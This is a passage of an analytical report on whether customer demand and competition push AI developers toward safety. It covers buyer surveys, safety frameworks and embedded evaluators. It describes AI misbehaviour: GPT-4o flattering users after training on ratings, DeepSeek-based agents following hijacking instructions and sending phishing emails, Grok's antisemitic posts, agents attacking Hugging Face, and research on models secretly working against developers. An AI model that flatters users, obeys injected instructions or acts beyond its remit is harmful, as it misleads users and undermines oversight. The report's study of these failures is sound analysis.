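In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, organizations that moved to a new model most often cited security and safety as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The four figures are too close for their order to mean much, but security and safety clearly mattered to many buyers.

In July 2025 Menlo Ventures reported, from a survey of about 150 people, that buyers chose models mainly for performance and rarely picked a cheaper model over a better one. Only 11% of respondents, or roughly 17 people, had changed vendor in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same company.

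Such loyalty can help or hurt the race to the top. A developer that wins customers through safety may keep them for years, as Daniela Amodei expects when she compares published failures to crash tests. But because most customers aren't looking for another vendor, they may also stay with a developer that falls behind on safety. Large companies can still shift work between developers without dropping one. Wang and colleagues found that 81% were using or testing at least three families of models.

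In two surveys, technology buyers ranked security or privacy above price. Quinn reports in *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY* that the consulting firm EY asked more than 1,500 companies how they choose technology and telecoms providers, and found that security outranked cost and performance. The research firm Futurum asked specifically about AI vendors, and data handling and privacy came second at 51%, behind technical expertise and ahead of price at 45%.

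"Security" in these surveys can mean several things. One buyer who ticks the box may be worried about where a supplier stores customer records, which has little to do with how a model behaves. Another may want resistance to prompt injection. Few are likely to be thinking about whether the developer has tested its model's ability to help people make biological weapons. The surveys are therefore evidence of demand for some kinds of product safety, but they provide almost no evidence about demand for measures that reduce risks to the public.

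Businesses can also say that security matters without choosing models on that basis. If they chose models as these answers suggest, the most resistant models in TELUS Digital's tests should have been the most popular, but most of the models they favoured did badly. Some of those businesses may have relied on their own additional safeguards.

### Consumers and the flattering chatbot

Business buyers at least have staff whose job is to look for problems, but most people who use a chatbot judge it by whether they like its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

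On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version praised bad ideas and agreed with people who were angry or having troubling thoughts. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The results of its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in trials against the old one seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

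OpenAI reversed the update because the model's flattery raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional dependence. The company said the model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases, even when user trials went well.

Consumers had both rewarded the flattery and punished it. One explanation is that a person in a trial sees only a pleasant answer to their own question. Once thousands of people compared their conversations, they saw that the model praised everybody, and the compliments lost their value. Public embarrassment then led the developer to correct the problem within days. That is encouraging for the race to the top, but a slightly less flattering model might have stayed in place for months.

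#### Why people's preferences can train a model to harm them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model.

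People who used a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on users' ratings, or judges a release by how many people return, would therefore see the harmful version as an improvement.

The mathematics of preference training shows how a mild taste for flattery can become a strong habit in the model. A common preference model gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

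$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose people choose the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time. The formula then gives flattery a bonus of about 0.4:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.4$$

Training pushes the model towards higher scores, so it learns to collect that bonus whenever it can, and it flatters even the 40% of people who preferred the plain answer. Adding a compliment is also much easier for the model than learning to correct a difficult mistake.

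A developer can counteract this with other rewards, but the balance between them matters. OpenAI's update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose an honest answer earns 1.0 from the main reward and 0.4 from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.8 and 0.9. If user ratings count for a fifth as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.08 to 0.98. If they count for three-fifths as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.34 to 1.24, even though the answers and the ratings are the same.

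Users rate conversations before they know the consequences. Someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may rate the conversation highly that evening and regret quitting a year later. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a partner or colleague, the other person doesn't get to rate the conversation. Better-informed customers would help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

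OpenAI again encountered demand for an agreeable chatbot in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The users who protested may have valued its warmth or writing style rather than its flattery, but a company tracking its subscriptions would have little reason to distinguish between these preferences.

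#### Distrust without much effect on use

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them used it. So distrust of AI in general doesn't stop people from using it, though it could still affect which chatbot they choose.

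Gioino doubts that advertising safety will win customers over. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance in their advertisements because such pictures made people think about crashes. Anthropic took the opposite approach with a television advertisement that included a burning house and rows of tombstones, and Sam Altman said he first thought it was satire. Passengers want safe aircraft, but if airlines can't attract them by talking about safety, they have little reason to compete on it. AI developers may have the same trouble with the public.

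### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon, a very large customer, objected to Anthropic's safety limits. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

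When the talks failed in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced he would label the company a supply chain risk, which meant the government could stop its contractors from using Claude. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

OpenAI stepped in with its own Pentagon deal within hours. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios reports that critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Whatever the terms, the Pentagon could almost immediately replace a supplier that insisted on its own limits.

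#### Consumers take Anthropic's side

Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts after the refusal. Limits on surveillance and weapons mostly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers, so this rise is the best evidence against the claim that buyers reward only the safety work that serves them.

The evidence is weaker than the chart position suggests, though. Download charts reflect a few days of new interest and don't measure how many people kept using the app or paid for it. The dispute gave Claude a great deal of publicity, and some people may have downloaded it to express their opinion of the Trump administration. Earlier in February, Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl commercial attacking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so a free download is worth little to it unless the person becomes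 a heavy user.

#### The courts disagree

The government had used two separate laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the labels in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one label, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one.

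The Washington court accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

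Whether customers want a steerable model depends on who does the steering, though developers often present steerability as something every customer wants. The public may regard a developer's ability to make its model refuse mass surveillance as a useful safeguard, but to the Pentagon it meant that a private company might interfere with its operations.

Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They argued that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Mythos for its cybersecurity abilities. On 18 November the government urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.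 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The contract was worth a little over 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The label could cost the company much more. Contractors that use Claude in government work now risk breaching their contracts, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the label took effect, so the label didn't drive most customers away. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, or the refusal might have won it some business.

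### Two less careful competitors

If customers pay for safety, developers with poor safety records should have trouble selling their models. Two test cases are DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

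The jailbreak result matters mainly to outsiders, but an agent that someone else can take over is a danger to its owner. Yet CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so many people evidently accepted a model with poor product safety. They may not have known about the problem, because most of the downloads came before the evaluation. Some may also have been researchers who never gave the model access to anything sensitive. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, so independent confirmation of its findings would be useful.

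Large businesses used DeepSeek much less. Menlo Ventures put its share of business use at 1% in July 2025, and attributed the slow adoption of open models partly to companies' reluctance to use Chinese developers' APIs. That reluctance could reflect security worries, politics or legal advice. Menlo also cited the difficulty of running open models and their performance lag of nine to twelve months, so a Chinese model with strong safeguards might have done little better.

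Grok's problems were much more public. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI, Grok's developer, alongside deals of the same size with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the award shows only that the scandal didn't stop the deal.

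The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, reacted more strongly at first. WIRED reported that the GSA dropped Grok from a planned offering after the posts. In September it signed an agreement anyway, at 42 cents per agency. The price was so low that the deal is little evidence of how much agencies wanted the model.

Grok caused another scandal around the start of 2026, when people used it to make sexualized images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and xAI restricted the feature. That January, Hegseth said Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks. Weeks later he moved to cut off Anthropic because of limits it had placed on its model. The Pentagon evidently cared more about a supplier's willingness to allow every lawful use than about its record of embarrassing failures.

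The scandals' effect on ordinary use is harder to determine. xAI released Grok 4, a more capable model, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, so any change in use that summer could reflect either event or both. Tully and colleagues don't list xAI among the leading suppliers to businesses at the end of 2025. The scandals may have deterred companies, but xAI had also entered the market later than its main rivals.

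### How to separate safety from quality

Market shares can't settle how much customers pay for safety, because developers change their models' safety, ability and price at the same time. An experiment could vary these separately. Researchers would show real buyers pairs of products that differ in price, coding performance and resistance to prompt injection, then ask which they would buy. If $s$ is safety, $q$ quality and $p$ price, they could describe the value of a product to a buyer as

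$$u = \beta_s s + \beta_q q - \beta_p p$$

Each $\beta$ measures how strongly a feature affects the choice, and $\beta_s / \beta_p$ gives the extra price buyers will pay for one more unit of safety. For example, if cutting successful attacks from 5% to 1% raises $u$ by 0.3, and each extra dollar per million tokens lowers it by 0.1, buyers would pay $3 more per million tokens for the safer model. The estimate would be more convincing if participants had to spend their company's money.

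Sales records could be used to check those answers. When an independent laboratory publishes the first comparison of how well models resist attacks, buyers learn something new about models that haven't changed. If the more resistant models then gain customers, especially in banking and health care, safety is probably the reason. Developers and cloud companies have the records to study this. A developer could also sell the same model with and without a defence against prompt injection, at different prices, and publish how many customers paid for the defence.

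Any test of whether customers pay for safety should treat each kind of safety work separately. A bank might pay several dollars more for a model that ignores instructions hidden in a payslip. Researchers should also offer the bank two otherwise identical models, only one of which has passed an outside test showing that it won't help people make biological weapons, and see whether the bank will pay anything extra for that one.

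## Do competitors copy safety practices?

A developer might run a biological-weapons test on its model because its rivals do, even if no bank would pay extra for a model that had passed. Anthropic's founders say this kind of copying has already happened, and they cite their company's frontier safety framework as one of their main examples. Readers can check this claim by comparing the dates and wording of different companies' frameworks.

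### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Four other large developers later published their own frameworks.

| Developer | Framework published | Months after Anthropic's |
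|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 |

In a February 2026 review of the policy's effects, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is about right for OpenAI but understates how long Google DeepMind took. xAI promised in its draft to publish a final version within three months, but took six.

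The five documents share a structure, but the companies promise different amounts in them. Anthropic numbered its sets of safeguards like the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI rated models from low to critical on four dangers and said it would release a model only if safeguards kept every rating at medium or below. Google DeepMind listed levels of ability that would call for stronger protection, but in its first version it didn't specify in advance which safeguards each level required. It published the framework months before early 2025, when it aimed to have it fully working.

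Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to cause a catastrophe. Under that wording, Meta's model might stop counting as uniquely dangerous once a rival released an equally dangerous one. xAI used test scores, and one of its conditions for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they don't believe. A company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones its models already meet, so rivals can copy the idea of a framework without copying its strictness.

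### Who was copying whom?

OpenAI published its framework soon after Anthropic's, which suggests imitation, but both companies may have been adopting the same outside proposal. People outside the two companies, including Paul Christiano, had developed the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, spent part of 2023 developing and pitching it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

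Governments were also pressing companies for safety plans. In July 2023 seven leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Before a summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI would have had reason to write a safety plan even if Anthropic had published nothing.

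Government pressure explains the later dates much better than imitation does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. These four would be unlikely to have published in the same fortnight if each had been reacting to lost customers or recruits.

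Anthropic may still have influenced what governments asked for. The Seoul commitments had the same conditional structure as Anthropic's policy, and officials find it easier to demand what a company has already shown is possible. Anthropic also says that the principles behind such voluntary policies informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Good practice could plausibly spread this way, but it relies on governments, and customers have no visible part in it.

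Governments also spread the practice of letting outsiders test models before release. In 2023 leading labs promised Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept the promise by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared any model before launch. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute's American counterpart access to new models before and after release (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*).

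### Classifiers, constitutions and shared tests

Anthropic says that some companies have built biological-weapons classifiers similar to its own, but the dates don't show that they copied it. Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers in early 2025 and activated its stricter weapons safeguards in May. In April, OpenAI was already screening requests to its o3 and o4-mini models for biological and chemical dangers. xAI described similar filters for Grok 4 in August. OpenAI's engineers may have learned from Anthropic's paper, but parallel development is more likely, because both companies' models were gaining worrying biological capabilities at around the same time and both companies had frameworks that called for safeguards against them.

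Karnofsky's account suggests that frameworks can have a large effect inside the company that adopts them. He says Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the product, keep their running costs low, handle customer complaints and exemption requests, and get partners offering Claude on other platforms to run the same protection. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed all this without a goal the whole company recognized, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

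A rival that adopts a demanding framework might therefore end up doing expensive safety work it hadn't planned, but one that adopts an easy framework won't. Developers of open-weight models can't fully copy the use of a classifier, because anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can leave the classifier out.

Companies have also published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was mostly a list of short principles for comparing answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, is more like a manual. It explains whose instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a business customer and a user disagree, and gives worked examples. In February 2025 OpenAI put the document in the public domain so others could reuse it.

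Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and put that in the public domain too. It also covers how Claude should weigh instructions from Anthropic, businesses and users. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, while Anthropic explains its reasons and leaves more to the model's judgement, so neither company simply copied the other's text, though each may have learned from the other. A business that builds a product on a model needs to know whose instructions the model will follow when they conflict, so one would expect competition to spread the practice of publishing this guidance.

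In August 2025 the two companies went further and tested each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models respected the order of authority among instructions well but did less well against jailbreaks. Both companies had relaxed some outside safeguards for the tests, so the results don't describe the products as sold. Still, tests like these can make a rival's strengths easier to copy by showing what they are.

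The Future of Life Institute's safety index offers a rough check on whether companies across the industry are copying each other's safety practices. In July 2025 the institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their grades and Google DeepMind had risen to a C. The institute adjusts its criteria between editions, so small changes mean little. But most of these grades would probably have risen if Anthropic had kept improving and its rivals had been quickly catching up.

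### The adoption problem

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that competition produces some safety improvements. When a model proves untrustworthy, customers complain and its developer hurries to fix it. If a rival's model has a similar fault, the rival then has to fix it too. But Adler argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls the challenge of getting every relevant developer to use safe enough practices the "adoption problem", and cites the 17 months Meta took to publish a framework as an example of how slowly competition spreads such practices.

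An invented example shows why a good average isn't enough. Suppose five developers could each build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, and each independently has an 80% chance of adopting an adequate safeguard. The chance that all five adopt it is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Somebody who wants to misuse a model has a two-in-three chance of finding at least one without the safeguard. Even if each developer's chance of adopting the safeguard rose to 90%, the chance of finding a model without it would still be 41%.

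Delays also matter more when AI improves faster. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the whole industry had sped up that much, a rival that took 17 months to copy a safeguard would make about as much progress without it as it would have made in 34 months at the earlier pace.

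Adler concludes that the race to the top also needs minimum rules. He credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that the race would be enough, though he thinks media coverage sometimes suggests it.

Governments have begun to set such minimums, but so far they mostly require developers to write and publish a framework, and developers still choose many of the thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code also commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025.

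A legal minimum can also end up below what a company already does. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". He thinks risk reports are valuable and often embarrass the companies that write them, but he doesn't know how a law could specify one that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game.

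### When companies copy each other's exceptions

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

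Critics saw OpenAI's exception as a race to the bottom written into policy, but OpenAI was not the first to include one. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. METR had recommended a similar exception in its original 2023 proposal, so that cautious companies wouldn't slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Some of the same people therefore proposed both the safeguards and the exception that can suspend them.

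The exception is reasonable in that withholding a model that helps people make weapons protects fewer people if a rival already sells a similar one. But one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their policies at once, and each company that relaxed its safeguards would give the next another reason to follow. The conditions in OpenAI's clause might slow this down, but OpenAI decides whether they have been met.

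### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with an assessment of the earlier versions. It said the policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged rivals to adopt similar standards. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but that mostly hadn't happened.

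One problem was that nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.

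Anthropic also found that it might be unable to meet its higher standards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, called protecting model weights from the most capable government hackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

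Anthropic separated what it planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It could have made its higher standards easier to meet instead, but said that would undermine the policy's purpose. In the process, it dropped its earlier promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell short. It replaced that promise with published safety goals, which it calls nonbinding and will grade itself on, and with risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts will review those reports in certain cases.

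The race to the top was supposed to bring other companies up to Anthropic's standard. They adopted similar documents, but too few accepted the most demanding commitments, and Anthropic then reduced its own commitments.

#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who worked on the revision, had argued for revisable policies before he joined Anthropic. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared early frameworks to the first version of a product, which a company releases quickly and improves as it finds problems. He thought critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they eventually resolved the open questions.

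Karnofsky says in his defence of version 3 that he never expected the policies to lead to a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the company's higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that it would have a similar effect. He thinks it would be a mistake for one company to do either alone.

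He also thinks the old policy gave people the wrong incentives. If calling a model dangerous triggers impossible requirements, staff have a reason to conclude that it isn't quite dangerous yet. He wants companies to reduce risk as much as they can for each unit of "business pain", and believes goals work best when ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal, and Anthropic largely achieved it.

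This is a good argument against promises that a company can't keep. But Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he had a large financial interest in the company's success.

#### What the critics say

One critic said that Anthropic employees had explained on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to stop, which some people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

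Others questioned the distinction between cautious and incautious companies, arguing that a cautious developer is no longer cautious in any useful sense if it speeds up to match a reckless one. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even its best safety practices are badly inadequate.

The policy's supporters did say in 2023 that it would change, and METR had recommended an escape clause. But rivals can't infer much about what a company will do from a promise it can rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive, so they have less reason to make the same promise.

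### A call to slow down together

By June 2026 Dario Amodei no longer thought that transparency laws were enough. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

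Amodei proposed that each leading developer take in outside evaluators with "employee-like access", who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Banks already have similar supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of other companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

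Amodei still described his plan as part of a race to the top, but much of it depends on companies not racing each other. He wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slower pace is like the safeguard in the two-lab game that wins too few customers to cover its cost, so each company needs another reason to accept it. He said some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support.

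In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. That is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

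Sam Altman responded on 12 September, within hours of the essay's appearance. He agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case of one company copying another's safety practice, because Altman was openly answering a named rival and did so quickly.

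The White House accord, signed later that month, extended a weaker version to more companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) joined OpenAI and Anthropic in promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't require the auditor to have a desk at the company or the same access as an employee.

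### Had the companies kept their pledges by December?

Anthropic had largely kept its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI signed quite different agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or what happens inside them.

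| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Separate questions for each organization |
| Information | Tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance |
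| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The six METR staff evaluating Anthropic can't see everything an employee might. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have no access to customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or the design of the models. Anthropic fears that design details could leak, since evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will generally seek to share those details when there is a strong enough reason. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly.

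METR is also the only organization in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators is the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. An evaluator that could lose a large partnership has a reason to be lenient, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other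 significant business with the labs they assess.

OpenAI had only partly kept Altman's promise of access like an employee's. Apollo has a team of six spending four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. These investigations are worthwhile, but they are limited to specific questions.

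Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such conversations can alert evaluators to problems they hadn't thought to look for. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them over time.

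Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, though he said Goodfire's role looked more like contract work. But he concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment, and noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The accord may have helped spread outside evaluation to companies that had promised nothing, while giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

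#### Anthropic's second appeal

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive again defended the race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He repeated that recruits spread Anthropic's practices by explaining to the companies they turned down what had attracted them to Anthropic, and added that customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect.

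Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but says candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever safety practice they think the company wants to hear about. Rivals would then get a false impression of what attracts researchers, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

Amodei also acknowledged that the race to the top works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He now wanted a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities stop companies from training or using models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts thought even such a law would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wanted a ban on AI too powerful for people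 to control.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were due to join them. The delay is real, but it probably isn't the kind of slowdown Karnofsky meant when he wrote in February that he didn't expect any leading company to slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's.

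Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides for itself when its preparations are good enough. The article still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

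Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He argues that a single company abandoning its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, which gives him good reason not to rely on other companies to follow voluntarily.

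## When agents exceed their instructions

Customers may pay for agents trained to stay within their instructions, because an agent that works for hours does most of that work while nobody is watching. They don't pay a developer for waiting 14 days before using a new model in its own research.

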